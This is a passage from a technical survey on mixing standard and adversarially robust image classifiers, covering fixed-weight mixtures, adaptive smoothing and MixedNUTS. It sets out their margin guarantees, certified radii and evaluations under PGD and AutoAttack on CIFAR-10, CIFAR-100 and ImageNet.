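The gain in clean accuracy is real, but it comes with a large loss of robustness. On CIFAR-10, the dummy-class network based on adversarial training is about six points more robust than a random choice between the original network and RobustBench's standard one, set to the same clean accuracy. The two-learner ResNet-18 from *Generalist++* has slightly higher clean accuracy than the dummy-class network and is more than 16 points more robust. It is also an ordinary network without a mapping step, so it has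 no dummy classes for AutoAttack to get stuck in.

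## Mixing the outputs of a standard and a robust classifier

A mixed classifier leaves a standard and a robust network unchanged, runs both on every image and averages their output probabilities. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, define its logit for class $i$ as

$$z^\alpha_i(x) = \log\big((1-\alpha)\,p^s_i(x) + \alpha\,p^r_i(x)\big).$$

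Here $p^s$ and $p^r$ are the probabilities from the standard and the robust classifier, and the mixing weight $\alpha$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The mixture is the standard classifier at $\alpha = 0$ and the robust one at $\alpha = 1$. Once the two classifiers are trained, the mixture needs no further training. The user can change $\alpha$ at any time, whereas changing the trade-off weight in TRADES requires training a new network.

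The logarithm never changes the predicted class, but it makes the mixture easier to test. Most attack programs take logits as input and apply the softmax function to them. If the inputs were probabilities instead, the softmax would flatten them, turning 1 and 0 into 0.73 and 0.27, and this could mask gradients. With the logarithm, the softmax returns exactly the mixed probabilities.

### Origins in locally biased smoothing

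The formula grew out of randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. The noise usually averages to zero, so it cannot help a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat and stays where it was. Anderson and Sojoudi (2022), in *Certified Robustness via Locally Biased Randomized Smoothing*, instead shift the image in a direction that depends on the image itself. For two classes labelled −1 and +1, with the sign of $g(x)$ as the original answer, their score is

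$$g(x) + \gamma\,h(x)\,\|\nabla g(x)\|_* .$$

Here $h(x)$, either −1 or +1, is a second, more robust classifier's prediction of the true class. Moving the image a distance $\gamma$ in the most effective direction changes $g$ by about $\gamma$ times the dual norm of its gradient. The formula shifts $g$ by this amount toward the predicted class, without random sampling.

The guess came from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image. Such classifiers get only about 35% of clean CIFAR-10 test images right, so Bai and colleagues replaced it with a robust neural network and extended the formula to many classes. They then tested whether the gradient factor was still useful by comparing four versions of it. Three used the gradients of one or both networks, and the fourth was the constant 1, which gave the best trade-off under PGD for all three pairs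 of networks they tried.

They explain that a gradient describes the network only at one point. A standard network can have a small gradient at an image and still change abruptly a few brightness steps away, so a small gradient is a poor reason to trust it. An attacker could also search within the perturbation budget for points where the gradient is small. With the constant, the score becomes a weighted average with $\alpha = \gamma/(1+\gamma)$.

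### Why the average uses probabilities

Averaging probabilities also worked better than averaging logits in these tests. For example, an attack might make the standard classifier give the right class a logit of 0 and a wrong class 30, while the robust classifier still gives them 4 and 1. If the robust classifier has weight $\alpha = 0.9$, the average logits are 3.6 for the right class and 3.9 for the wrong one, so the mixture picks the wrong class.

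The robust classifier's probabilities in this example are 0.95 and 0.05, and the standard classifier's are almost exactly 0 and 1. Their weighted averages are 0.86 and 0.14, so the mixture predicts the correct class. The standard classifier can add at most $1-\alpha$ to the probability of a class, however large its logits become, whereas its contribution would have no limit if the logits were mixed instead.

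### The margin that protects a prediction

This limit leads to a guarantee based on the confidence margin, the gap between a classifier's two highest class probabilities. Let $y$ be the robust classifier's prediction for an image $x$, and let $\alpha$ be at least 1/2. Suppose that at every perturbed image $x'$ within the budget, and for every other class $i$,

$$p^r_y(x') - p^r_i(x') \;\ge\; \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

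The mixture then also predicts $y$ at every such $x'$. To prove this, subtract the mixed probability of class $i$ from that of class $y$:

$$(1-\alpha)\big(p^s_y(x') - p^s_i(x')\big) + \alpha\big(p^r_y(x') - p^r_i(x')\big).$$

The standard classifier's probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the first bracket is at least −1. The second is at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ by assumption. The whole expression is therefore at least

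$$-(1-\alpha) + \alpha\cdot\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} = 0,$$

and no other class can overtake $y$. An exact tie would require the standard classifier to give one class a probability of exactly 1, which softmax does only through rounding.

The proof assumes nothing about the standard classifier, which may be completely wrong under attack. Without such assumptions, the threshold cannot be lower. If the robust classifier's margin falls below the threshold at some perturbed image, a standard classifier that is certain of the runner-up class for that image would change the mixture's answer.

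The required margin is 1 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 0.667 at 0.6, 0.333 at 0.75 and 0.111 at 0.9. When $\alpha$ is below 0.5, the required margin exceeds 1, the largest margin possible. At $\alpha = 0.4$, for example, a robust classifier that is completely certain of the right class contributes 0.4 to that class, while a misled standard classifier can contribute 0.6 to a wrong one. Such a mixture may still classify some attacked images correctly, but only because the attack fails to mislead the standard classifier enough.

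The guarantee preserves the robust classifier's prediction even when that prediction is wrong. If the robust classifier mislabels a clean image with a margin above the threshold, the mixture mislabels it too. A higher $\alpha$ therefore protects more attacked images but lets the standard classifier correct fewer of the robust classifier's errors on clean images.

### From a margin to a certified radius

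Nobody can check the margin at every perturbed image one by one. A Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change, makes one evaluation at the original image enough. If the robust classifier's probability for class $i$ changes by at most $L_i$ per unit of perturbation, the mixture keeps the prediction $y$ for every perturbation no larger than

$$r = \min_{i\neq y}\frac{p^r_y(x)-p^r_i(x)-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}{L_y+L_i}.$$

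The numerator is the amount of clean margin that an attacker can remove before the guarantee fails, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which the margin can shrink. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a clean margin of 0.9, and probabilities that can each change by at most 0.1 within 8/255, an attack at that budget can reduce the margin only to 0.7. This is still above the 0.667 threshold, and the certified radius is 9.3/255. The robust classifier alone has a certified radius of 36/255, so mixing removes most of the certified radius.

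Robust networks trained with TRADES or adversarial training have no known Lipschitz constant small enough to be useful. Bai and colleagues therefore used PGD to estimate how far each class's probability moves within 8/255 for the TRADES network with $\beta = 6$. The average was 0.125. If the probabilities of the predicted class and the second most probable class both moved by that amount, a clean margin of about 0.92 would be enough at $\alpha = 0.6$.

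That average covers all ten classes, so the changes add up to about 1.25 for a typical image. If the predicted class and its rival account for most of this total, each could change by 0.5 or more, and no clean margin would be large enough. PGD may also miss larger changes. The estimate gives some idea of how smooth the network is, but it does not certify any predictions.

Randomized smoothing does provide true certificates, for perturbations measured in the $\ell_2$ norm. If the robust component adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $y'$ is its second choice, the certified radius of the mixture is

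$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha p^r_y(x)\big) - \Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha p^r_{y'}(x) + 1-\alpha\big)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 0.95 and 0.03, the radius is 0.88 for the smoothed classifier alone and 0.37 for a mixture with $\alpha = 0.8$.

A mixture can use a component with more noise, because the standard classifier makes up for some of the lost clean accuracy. Bai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by choosing $\alpha$ so that the mixture matched the clean accuracy of a single smoothed network with less noise. With the Lipschitz bound for both, the mixture certified more images at large radii and fewer at small ones. With the tighter bound above, the single network certified more images than it had with the Lipschitz bound. Bai and colleagues suspect that smoothed networks often classify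 strongly perturbed images correctly but with low confidence, which makes them poor components for a mixture.

### Measured margins at a mixing weight of 0.6

A mixture works well if the robust classifier has large margins on attacked images it classifies correctly and small margins on clean images it misclassifies. Bai and colleagues measured the average margins of two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, the same two whose accuracies were used for the coin toss.

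| Images | Standard, when correct | Standard, when wrong | Robust, when correct | Robust, when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.982 | 0.698 | 0.854 | 0.434 |
| PGD (20 steps) | 0.602 | 0.998 | 0.768 | 0.635 |
| AutoAttack | none correct | 0.986 | 0.774 | 0.553 |

When the robust classifier gets an attacked image right with the average margin of 0.768, at $\alpha = 0.6$ it gives the correct class a lead of $0.6 \times 0.768 = 0.46$ over any other class. The standard classifier can give a wrong class a lead of at most 0.40. The correct class therefore wins by 0.06 even if the standard classifier is certain of the wrong answer, as it nearly is when PGD fools it.

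If the robust classifier gets a clean image wrong with the average margin of 0.434, and the correct class is its second choice, it gives the wrong class a weighted lead of 0.26. If the standard classifier is right with its average margin of 0.982, it gives the correct class a weighted lead of 0.39, so the mixture corrects the error. The standard classifier has the smaller weight in both cases, but it decides the clean one because the robust classifier's margin is small.

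The mean margin does not show how many images lack this guarantee. Among attacked images that the robust classifier gets right, the median margin is 0.933 but the mean is 0.768, so a minority must have much smaller margins. For example, if three quarters of these images had a margin of 0.95 and the rest had 0.22, the mean would be about 0.77. The images with the smaller margin would have no guarantee at $\alpha = 0.6$, and they would account for 11 percentage points of the robust classifier's 44.17% accuracy under PGD.

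The margins of the clean errors are also uneven, with a median of 0.378 and a mean of 0.434, so some are far above the average. At this mixing weight, the mixture cannot correct any error with a margin of 0.667 or more. It can correct the others only if the standard classifier is right on the image, which is not always the case.

In the AutoAttack row, the robust classifier's average margin when correct is slightly higher than under PGD, even though AutoAttack is the stronger attack and Bai and colleagues modified it to keep the perturbation with the smallest margin. This is probably because AutoAttack succeeds on another 3.4% of the test images, which likely had small margins under PGD and are now excluded from the average.

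Other robust networks show the same pattern. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared models with different architectures and training losses on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, after rescaling each model's logits to a common range. Every model had a higher median margin on correct predictions than on wrong ones, for both clean and attacked images. Some training methods may still produce worse components for a mixture than others. MART and similar losses, for instance, leave many attacked training images with logit margins near zero, so a network trained with them might need a high $\alpha$ to keep its robustness in a mixture.

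### How accuracy changes with the mixing weight

Bai and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 for the two ResNet-18 networks and ran 20-step PGD separately against the standard classifier, the robust classifier and the mixture. In the first two cases, they tested the perturbed images on the mixture. Clean accuracy fell from 95.28% to 83.53% as $\alpha$ rose.

As $\alpha$ rises, perturbations made for the standard classifier do less damage to the mixture, and those made for the robust classifier do more. The two networks have different weaknesses, and a perturbation that fools the robust classifier often leaves the standard classifier's answer unchanged. A mixture with a small $\alpha$ can therefore look robust if the attacker targets only the robust classifier.

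When the attack targets the mixture itself, accuracy is near zero for small $\alpha$. Around $\alpha = 0.5$, it jumps to more than 30%, about two thirds of what the robust classifier achieves alone. Above 0.5, accuracy under attack continues to rise while clean accuracy declines slowly, so the useful values of $\alpha$ are all in this upper half.

The median margin partly explains the jump. Half of the attacked images that the robust classifier gets right have a margin of at least 0.933, which is enough once $\alpha$ reaches $1/(1+0.933)$, or 0.517. If PGD came close to finding the smallest margins, these margins alone would protect about 22% of the test images. The rest of the accuracy has to come from images without a guarantee, on which PGD fails to find one perturbation that both misleads the standard classifier and sufficiently weakens the robust one.

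Once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.55, perturbations computed against either component alone are never more effective on the mixture than those computed against the mixture itself. Bai and colleagues take this as evidence that the mixture does not depend on masked gradients, since masking often makes perturbations transferred from another model stronger than direct ones. This check is useful but covers only perturbations transferred from the two components. An attack with a better loss could still find more errors than PGD does.

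For the three pairs of networks used to design the formula, a suitable mixture halved the robust classifier's clean error rate and kept 80% of its accuracy under PGD. If the same proportions held for the ResNet-18 networks in the table, the mixture would have about 91.8% clean and 35% robust accuracy. Choosing randomly between the two classifiers would give about 13% robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy.

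### The comparison with TRADES

A mixture should also beat a single network trained to balance clean and robust accuracy. To test this, Bai and colleagues used four WideResNet-34-10 networks trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10: the published one with $\beta = 6$ and three of their own with $\beta$ values of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Setting $\beta$ to 0 removes the penalty and leaves ordinary training. They then mixed the outputs of the $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 6$ networks, so the mixture had the same endpoints as the TRADES curve.

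Between those endpoints, the mixture's curve lies well above the TRADES curve under 20-step PGD. At one point on its curve, the mixture has 89.19% clean and 53.73% robust accuracy, matching a network of the same architecture that Bai and colleagues trained with instance-adaptive budgets. Lowering $\alpha$ raises clean accuracy to about 92.5% and reduces robust accuracy to about 50%, a trade-off that the instance-adaptive network, a single point on the plot, does not offer.

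Mixing a different standard network, a ResNet-18, with the same robust TRADES network using a fixed $\alpha$ gave 52.6% accuracy under PGD at 90% clean accuracy. Choosing randomly between the two networks would give about 29%.

#### Missing values of β

The TRADES curve has only two points between its ends, both at low values of $\beta$, so the straight line from $\beta = 0.3$ to $\beta = 6$ could run well below the accuracies that TRADES would achieve in between. Zhang and colleagues' original results include a WideResNet-34-10 trained with $\beta = 1$, which falls in this gap. Its accuracy was about half a point below the mixture's 89.19% on clean images and 4.6 points below the mixture's 53.73% under 20-step PGD. The two groups' PGD tests may differ in detail, but the missing values of $\beta$ probably do not explain the mixture's lead.

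#### The attack

Measuring robustness with PGD is a more serious concern. Xie and colleagues tested a combination of a standard and a robust network, and its robust accuracy was 6.9 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, a far larger gap than for ordinary robust networks. That combination used a learned mixing weight, so the gap may be different with a fixed weight. If it were the same, most of the 4.6-point lead over TRADES at $\beta = 1$ would disappear.

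*MixedNUTS* repeats the comparison on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the same four values of $\beta$, and tests its mixed classifiers using versions of AutoAttack adapted to them. The curve of the plain mixture again lies well above that of TRADES. With this sample size, the standard error is about 1.6 points at 50% accuracy, so the test is better evidence that the mixture leads than of how large the lead is.

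#### Two networks at inference

The mixture has twice as many parameters as each TRADES network and takes about twice as much computation to classify an image. Bai and colleagues therefore trained a larger TRADES network that matched the mixture in size and computation, without changing the other training settings. It was no better than the original TRADES network on either clean or robust accuracy.

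They suspect that the old training schedule did not suit the larger network, which makes that network a weak control. With the tuned settings of Pang and colleagues, doubling the width of a TRADES network raised clean accuracy by about one point and robust accuracy by 0.6 points. A well-trained larger network would therefore probably close some of the gap, but a gain of that size would leave much of the lead measured under PGD.

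Mixing adds less computation and fewer parameters when the standard classifier is smaller than the robust one. In a CIFAR-100 example from *MixedNUTS*, adding a standard ResNet-152 to a robust WideResNet-70-16 increases computation by 39% and the number of parameters by 87%. Averaging the two outputs takes almost no computation.

With the same pair, a fixed-weight mixture gains little on a harder data set. The robust classifier alone has 75.22% clean accuracy on the full test set and about 43.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 images. On 1,000 images, the plain mixture has 77.6% clean accuracy and 39.9% under AutoAttack, so it gains 2.4 points of clean accuracy and loses 3.1 points of robust accuracy. This is still about three points more robust than choosing between the two classifiers at random at the same clean accuracy, but the mixture's clean accuracy remains far below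 the standard classifier's 91.38%. When the robust classifier's weight is high enough to protect its correct answers, the mixture also keeps too many of its clean errors. Learned mixing weights and reshaped confidences are meant to reduce this problem.

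## Mixing weights that depend on the input or on confidence

A fixed mixing weight is a compromise because the best weight varies from image to image. The robust classifier is usually the better choice on an attacked image, but not always. Bai and colleagues ran 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 against mixtures with many values of $\alpha$, the robust network's weight, then tested the two ResNet-18 components separately on the perturbed images. The robust network did better for every $\alpha$ up to 0.9967. Above that value, the standard network did better because the attack targeted almost only the robust network, which has different weaknesses.

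Adaptive smoothing trains a third network to set $\alpha$ for each image. MixedNUTS, a later method from the same group, keeps $\alpha$ constant and instead transforms the classifiers' confidence, so that the standard classifier can easily determine the mixture's prediction when the robust classifier has low confidence.

### An ideal weight exists

Bai and colleagues proved that some function $\alpha(x)$ gives a mixture the clean accuracy of its standard classifier and the robust accuracy of its robust one. The main assumption is that no perturbed image lies within the budget of two images with different labels. Every perturbed image $x'$ then has a single true label, and the function can be

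$$\alpha(x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the standard classifier is right at } x', \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The mixture uses the standard classifier's prediction wherever it is correct and the robust classifier's prediction everywhere else, so the mixture is correct whenever either classifier is.

Computing this function requires the true label, which is what the classifier is supposed to find. The same assumption also guarantees that some function returns the correct label for every perturbed image, so the theorem gives no particular reason to prefer mixing. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that a good $\alpha(x)$ may be hard to find, but they hope a network can approximate one well enough, since even a constant weight helps.

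### The mixing network

The mixing network is a modified ResNet-18, modelled on a 2017 detector of adversarial images. It takes internal features from both classifiers, after the first convolutional layer and after the second block of layers. The 2017 detector used features from only one layer of one network. A sigmoid function converts the mixing network's output to a number between 0 and 1. Both classifiers stay fixed while the mixing network is trained.

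If the mixing network is trained with the obvious loss, the mixture's cross-entropy on the true label ($L_{\mathrm{CE}}$), it never learns when to prefer the standard classifier. The robust classifier has nearly memorized its training images, so it looks reliable during training even when the attack targets it directly. Under ten-step PGD, the robust ResNet-18 correctly classifies 93.01% of training images but only 45.55% of test images.

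A binary cross-entropy, $L_{\mathrm{BCE}}$, avoids this by giving $\alpha$ itself a target of 0 or 1, depending on whether and how someone has attacked the image. But it ignores how much the choice matters for each image. The full loss combines the two:

$$c_1 L_{\mathrm{CE}} + c_2 L_{\mathrm{BCE}} + c_3\, L_{\mathrm{CE}}\,L_{\mathrm{BCE}}.$$

The best of twelve settings was $c_1 = 0$, $c_2 = 1.5$ and $c_3 = 0.2$, which simplifies the loss to $(1.5 + 0.2\,L_{\mathrm{CE}})\,L_{\mathrm{BCE}}$. The factor in brackets is 1.51 when the mixture gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 and 2.10 when it gives 0.05, so the choice of $\alpha$ counts about 40% more for the second image.

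To compare these settings, Bai and colleagues shifted each mixing network's output until the mixture had 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best loss gave 55.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD, and sharpening the sigmoid raised this to 55.7%. A constant $\alpha$ gave 52.6% at the same clean accuracy, so the learned weight raises robust accuracy by about three points on this data set, at least under PGD.

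### Training against stronger attacks

A mixing network gives the attacker something new to aim at. By perturbing the image so that $\alpha$ falls, the attacker can hand the decision to the standard classifier. Bai and colleagues trained the network against three attacks in turn:

- Grey-box PGD can use the gradients of both classifiers but not of the mixing network.
- White-box PGD can use all three.
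- The AutoAttack version trains only on the two forms of APGD, because FAB and Square are slow, but the tests include all four parts.

During training they also varied the budget and the number of steps, and added a randomly weighted term that pushes $\alpha$ down. The last column of the table shows results under an adaptive attack, which is AutoAttack plus an extra APGD run designed to lower $\alpha$. All figures are percentages.

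| Data set and training attack | Clean | Grey-box PGD | White-box PGD | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, grey-box PGD | 92.05 | 57.22 | 56.63 | 40.04 | 39.85 |
| CIFAR-10, white-box PGD | 92.07 | 57.25 | 57.09 | 40.02 | 39.70 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 91.51 | 56.30 | 56.29 | 42.78 | 42.66 |
| CIFAR-100, grey-box PGD | 83.99 | 40.04 | 30.59 | 23.54 | 23.78 |
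| CIFAR-100, white-box PGD | 83.96 | 39.80 | 34.48 | 26.37 | 26.17 |
| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | 80.90 | 39.26 | 38.92 | 32.94 | 32.80 |

On CIFAR-100, the network trained on grey-box PGD loses 9.5 points of accuracy when the attacker can use its gradient, and another seven under AutoAttack. Training against APGD recovers most of that loss but lowers clean accuracy by three points. On the 10,000 test images, the robust classifier alone has 69.17% clean accuracy and 36.98% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the final mixture has 80.90% and 32.94%. The mixture's robust accuracy is much higher than the roughly 17.5% that choosing at random between the two classifiers would give at the same clean accuracy.

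The trade-off is worse on CIFAR-10, where the robust component is the published TRADES network with $\beta = 6$. Compared with that network, the best mixture gains 6.6 points on clean images and loses 10.3 under AutoAttack, though random choice would still do far worse, at about 19%. The loss almost disappears under white-box PGD, where the mixture keeps 56.29%, practically the same as the 56.61% that Zhang and colleagues reported for the TRADES network alone. The three-point advantage over a constant weight is therefore also less convincing, because Bai and colleagues measured it with PGD.

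### Attacks missing from training

The table shows that the mixing network copes with the attacks it was trained on but does much less well against stronger ones, a weakness it shares with detectors of adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that an attacker who targets a classifier and its detector together can bring the detection rate close to zero. The detector that Bai and colleagues adapted was among those they defeated.

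Bai and colleagues answer that more varied training attacks should produce a more general detector, but they admit that nobody knows how much variety is enough. Their evidence can't settle this, because AutoAttack's strongest parts on ordinary networks are the two forms of APGD, and the final mixing network had already been trained against both. The test therefore contains little that is both strong and new. The adaptive version lowers accuracy by less than 0.2 points, but it also builds on APGD.

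Narrowing the range of $\alpha$ gives some protection that doesn't rely on detection. In the strongest CIFAR-10 mixture, Bai and colleagues let $\alpha$ vary only between 0.96 and 1. An attacker with complete control of the mixing network could lower $\alpha$ only to 0.96, and by the margin guarantee for fixed weights, the mixture would still keep every robust prediction with a margin of at least 0.042. The two strongest CIFAR-100 mixtures use ranges of 0.84 to 0.99 and 0.815 to 0.915, so the required margins are 0.19 and 0.23.

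These limits apply only at test time. During training, $\alpha$ can take any value so that the attacks explore the network's weaknesses fully. Limiting the range seems to help in practice too. RobustBench lists a version of the CIFAR-100 mixture from the table with 80.18% clean accuracy, 0.7 points lower than in the ablation, and 35.15% accuracy under AutoAttack, 2.2 points higher. Bai and colleagues also rescaled the logits in their final mixtures, so the narrower range may not explain all of the improvement.

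### MixedNUTS and the one-hot standard classifier

MixedNUTS relies on the robust classifier being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and is designed to widen that difference. It has no mixing network and needs no training.

A standard classifier, by contrast, is often most confident when an attack has fooled it. Bai and colleagues remove this confidence information by giving the predicted class a probability of 1 and every other class 0 (a one-hot output). This changes very little under attack, because the classifier's confidence in wrong answers is already close to 1, but it gives more weight to less certain correct answers on clean images.

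With a one-hot output the mixture becomes a switch. If the classifiers disagree, the mixture returns the robust classifier's answer only when

$$p^r_{y} - p^r_{j} > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha},$$

where $y$ is the robust classifier's prediction and $j$ is the standard classifier's. No third class can win. The direct benefit is small. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images with clean accuracy held at 82.8%, the one-hot output raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.3% to 41.6%, a difference of three images. The more useful consequence is that tuning now requires only the robust classifier's outputs, so anyone can swap in a better standard classifier later without tuning again.

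### Reshaping the robust classifier's logits

MixedNUTS passes the robust logits $z$ through this transformation before the softmax:

$$\hat z_i = \frac{z_i - \mathrm{mean}(z)}{\mathrm{std}(z)}, \qquad v_i = \mathrm{GELU}(\hat z_i + c), \qquad z'_i = s\,\mathrm{sign}(v_i)\,|v_i|^p.$$

Layer normalization, the first step, puts every image's logits on the same scale. Adding the negative constant $c$ then pushes all but the largest logits below zero. GELU is a smooth function, $\mathrm{GELU}(u) = u\,\Phi(u)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. Raising the result to a power $p$ above 1 enlarges numbers greater than 1 and shrinks smaller ones, and $s$ sets the final scale.

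For CIFAR-100, the chosen values are $s = 0.612$, $c = -2.14$, $p = 3.57$ and $\alpha = 0.986$. The table shows the steps for two invented images. In both, the runner-up has a logit of 5, and half of the remaining 98 classes have a logit of 2 and the other half −2. The only difference is the top logit, which is 10 for the confident prediction and 6 for the contested one.

| Step | Confident: top class | Confident: runner-up | Contested: top class | Contested: runner-up |
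|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 10 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Original probability | 0.977 | 0.007 | 0.438 | 0.161 |
| After normalization | 4.34 | 2.14 | 2.77 | 2.30 |
| After adding $c$ | 2.20 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| After GELU | 2.17 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| After the power and scale | 9.74 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| New probability | 0.994 | 0.0001 | 0.0104 | 0.0100 |

The confident prediction's margin rises slightly, from 0.970 to 0.994. The contested prediction's margin falls from 0.277 to 0.0004, leaving the hundred classes almost equally likely. With $\alpha = 0.986$, the robust classifier's answer is certain to stand only if its margin is at least 0.0142. The mixture therefore keeps the robust classifier's answer for the confident image whatever the standard classifier predicts, and uses the standard classifier's answer for the contested one.

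The transformation almost never changes the robust classifier's own prediction. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 75.22% with or without it.

### Choosing the four parameters

The search for $s$, $p$, $c$ and $\alpha$ has two competing aims. The mixture should protect nearly all the attacked images that the robust classifier gets right, and it should leave as many of that classifier's clean errors as possible open to correction. The steps are:

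1. Collect the normalized logits of the clean images that the robust classifier gets wrong.
2. Attack 1,000 images with a version of APGD that returns the perturbation with the smallest margin, and collect the logits of those the classifier still gets right.
3. For each of 512 combinations of $s$, $p$ and $c$, transform both sets of logits. Find the margin $q$ that 98.5% of the attacked images reach, and set $\alpha = 1/(1+q)$.
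4. Choose the combination that leaves the fewest clean errors with a margin of $q$ or more.

For ImageNet, the target in step 3 is 99%. The attack takes about an hour for CIFAR-100 and three hours for ImageNet on one graphics card, while the search takes under ten seconds on a laptop. A lower target moves the mixture towards clean accuracy, and the stored attack results can be reused.

On CIFAR-100, the best combination leaves 50.0% of the clean errors open to correction. The exact shape of the transformation hardly matters. Without GELU, the search selects a higher power of 10.5, which compensates and leaves 49.6% open. Bai and colleagues chose GELU mainly because it allows smaller powers, which are numerically safer. The values of $s$, $p$ and $c$ chosen for CIFAR-10 all lie at the edge of the search grid, so a wider grid might have found a slightly better combination.

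The method is too optimistic because step 2 attacks the robust classifier before the transformation, since repeating the attack for all 512 combinations would take too long. When Bai and colleagues attacked the transformed CIFAR-100 classifier, the margins were smaller. With these margins, protecting 98.5% of the attacked images would have left only a third of the clean errors correctable. In the final tests, the mixtures kept about 98% of their robust component's accuracy on all three data sets, slightly below the targets.

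### A surrogate for the missing gradients

A small change to an image usually leaves a one-hot output unchanged, so the gradient through the standard classifier is zero. GELU followed by a high power is also nearly flat around zero. An attacker who follows the mixture's gradient therefore learns nothing about how to fool the standard classifier, and often little about how to weaken the robust one. Both transformations cause this gradient masking, although the designers introduced them for other reasons.

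Their adaptive attack takes its gradients from a smoother substitute,

$$\log\big((1-\alpha_d)\,p^s + 0.9\,\alpha_d\,p^r + 0.1\,\alpha_d\,\hat p^r\big),$$

and tests the resulting images on the real mixture. Here $p^s$ contains the standard classifier's ordinary probabilities, $p^r$ and $\hat p^r$ are the robust classifier's probabilities before and after the transformation, and $\alpha_d$ is a separate mixing weight. The APGD and FAB parts of AutoAttack use this substitute, while Square needs no gradients and attacks the real mixture directly.

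The 0.9 and 0.1 affect the measured robustness. With only the transformed probabilities in the robust part, the attack left 42.97% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Including the original ones lowered this to 41.80%. The robust component alone has 42.67%, so the weaker attack would have made the mixture look more robust than that component. Square broke 12 images that the weaker gradient attacks had missed, but no additional images after the change. Those 12 images are 0.12% of the test set, too few to trigger AutoAttack's warning.

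Bai and colleagues also tried a version of the attack that computes the loss from the real mixture's output and takes only the gradient from the substitute. This version was slightly weaker, leaving accuracy at 41.91% instead of 41.80% on CIFAR-100 and 70.08% instead of 69.71% on CIFAR-10. RobustBench lists both CIFAR-100 figures, with 41.80% as the best known result.

Neither version proves that the remaining images are safe. An attack has to fool the standard classifier and make the robust one unsure, and the substitute combines these aims in a fixed balance. A different balance might work better on some images.

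### Results against the robust components

The next table compares the strongest mixtures with their robust components. Each cell gives the clean accuracy and then the accuracy under AutoAttack, both in percent. MixedNUTS is tested with the adaptive version of AutoAttack. The last column instead gives the robust accuracy that choosing randomly between the two components would guarantee at the mixture's clean accuracy.

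| Data set and method | Robust component | Mixture | Random choice, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adaptive smoothing | 93.25 / 70.69 | 95.23 / 68.06 | 44.0 |
| CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS | 93.27 / 71.07 | 95.19 / 69.71 | 45.0 |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing | 75.22 / 42.67 | 85.21 / 38.72 | 16.3 |
| CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS | 75.22 / 42.67 | 83.08 / 41.80 | 21.9 |
| ImageNet, MixedNUTS | 78.92 / 59.56 | 81.48 / 58.50 | 38.6 |

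MixedNUTS improves clean accuracy most on CIFAR-100, because the standard classifier there is 16 points more accurate on clean images than the robust one. On this dataset, MixedNUTS gains 7.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.9 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it gains 1.9 and loses 1.4, and on ImageNet it gains 2.6 and loses 1.1.

On the same 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, MixedNUTS has 82.8% clean accuracy and 41.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 77.6% and 39.9% for the fixed-weight mixture. The clean gain is much larger than chance would explain, and since both accuracies rose, the transformation does more than trade one for the other. Using GELU alone, without tuned parameters, gave only 77.9% and 40.4%.

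Adaptive smoothing and MixedNUTS used the same two classifiers on CIFAR-100. Adaptive smoothing has 2.1 points more clean accuracy and 3.1 points less robust accuracy. One MixedNUTS variant, which Bai and colleagues tuned on only 100 images, reached 85.1% clean and 39.5% robust accuracy on the 1,000-image sample. This roughly matches adaptive smoothing without a third network. Adaptive smoothing's third network, the mixing network, raises the extra computation per image from 39% to about 51% of what the robust classifier needs alone.

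Bai and colleagues searched for the four MixedNUTS parameters using 1,000 of the images that they also used in the final tests. With so few parameters, overfitting should be slight, and on CIFAR-100 the mixture did marginally better on the images not used in the search. On ImageNet, robust accuracy was lower on the 4,000 images not used in the search (57.93%) than on the 1,000 that were (60.80%), though chance could explain the gap.

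### Tests by other groups

Xie and colleagues tested both methods in 2024. On CIFAR-10, adaptive smoothing's combined classifier ranked first under PGD but third under AutoAttack. They tested MixedNUTS on ImageNet. The figures below are robust accuracies in percent, and PGD used 100 steps.

| Classifier | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, probability margin | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust component | 73.60 | 71.34 | 70.70 |
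| CIFAR-10, adaptive smoothing | 74.96 | 69.49 | 68.06 |
| ImageNet, robust component | 59.47 | 57.97 | 57.26 |
| ImageNet, MixedNUTS | 67.55 | 59.20 | 58.31 |

The gap between the attacks is even larger for MixedNUTS. PGD with cross-entropy overstates the robustness of MixedNUTS by more than nine points compared with AutoAttack, but overstates its component's robustness by only two.

Adaptive smoothing trails its robust component by about 3.5 points under the group's ensemble of 17 attacks, compared with 2.6 points under AutoAttack. It is still a far better compromise than random choice. The extra attacks kept breaking new images long after they had stopped doing so on the other networks, which suggests that no single attack covers the mixture's weaknesses well.

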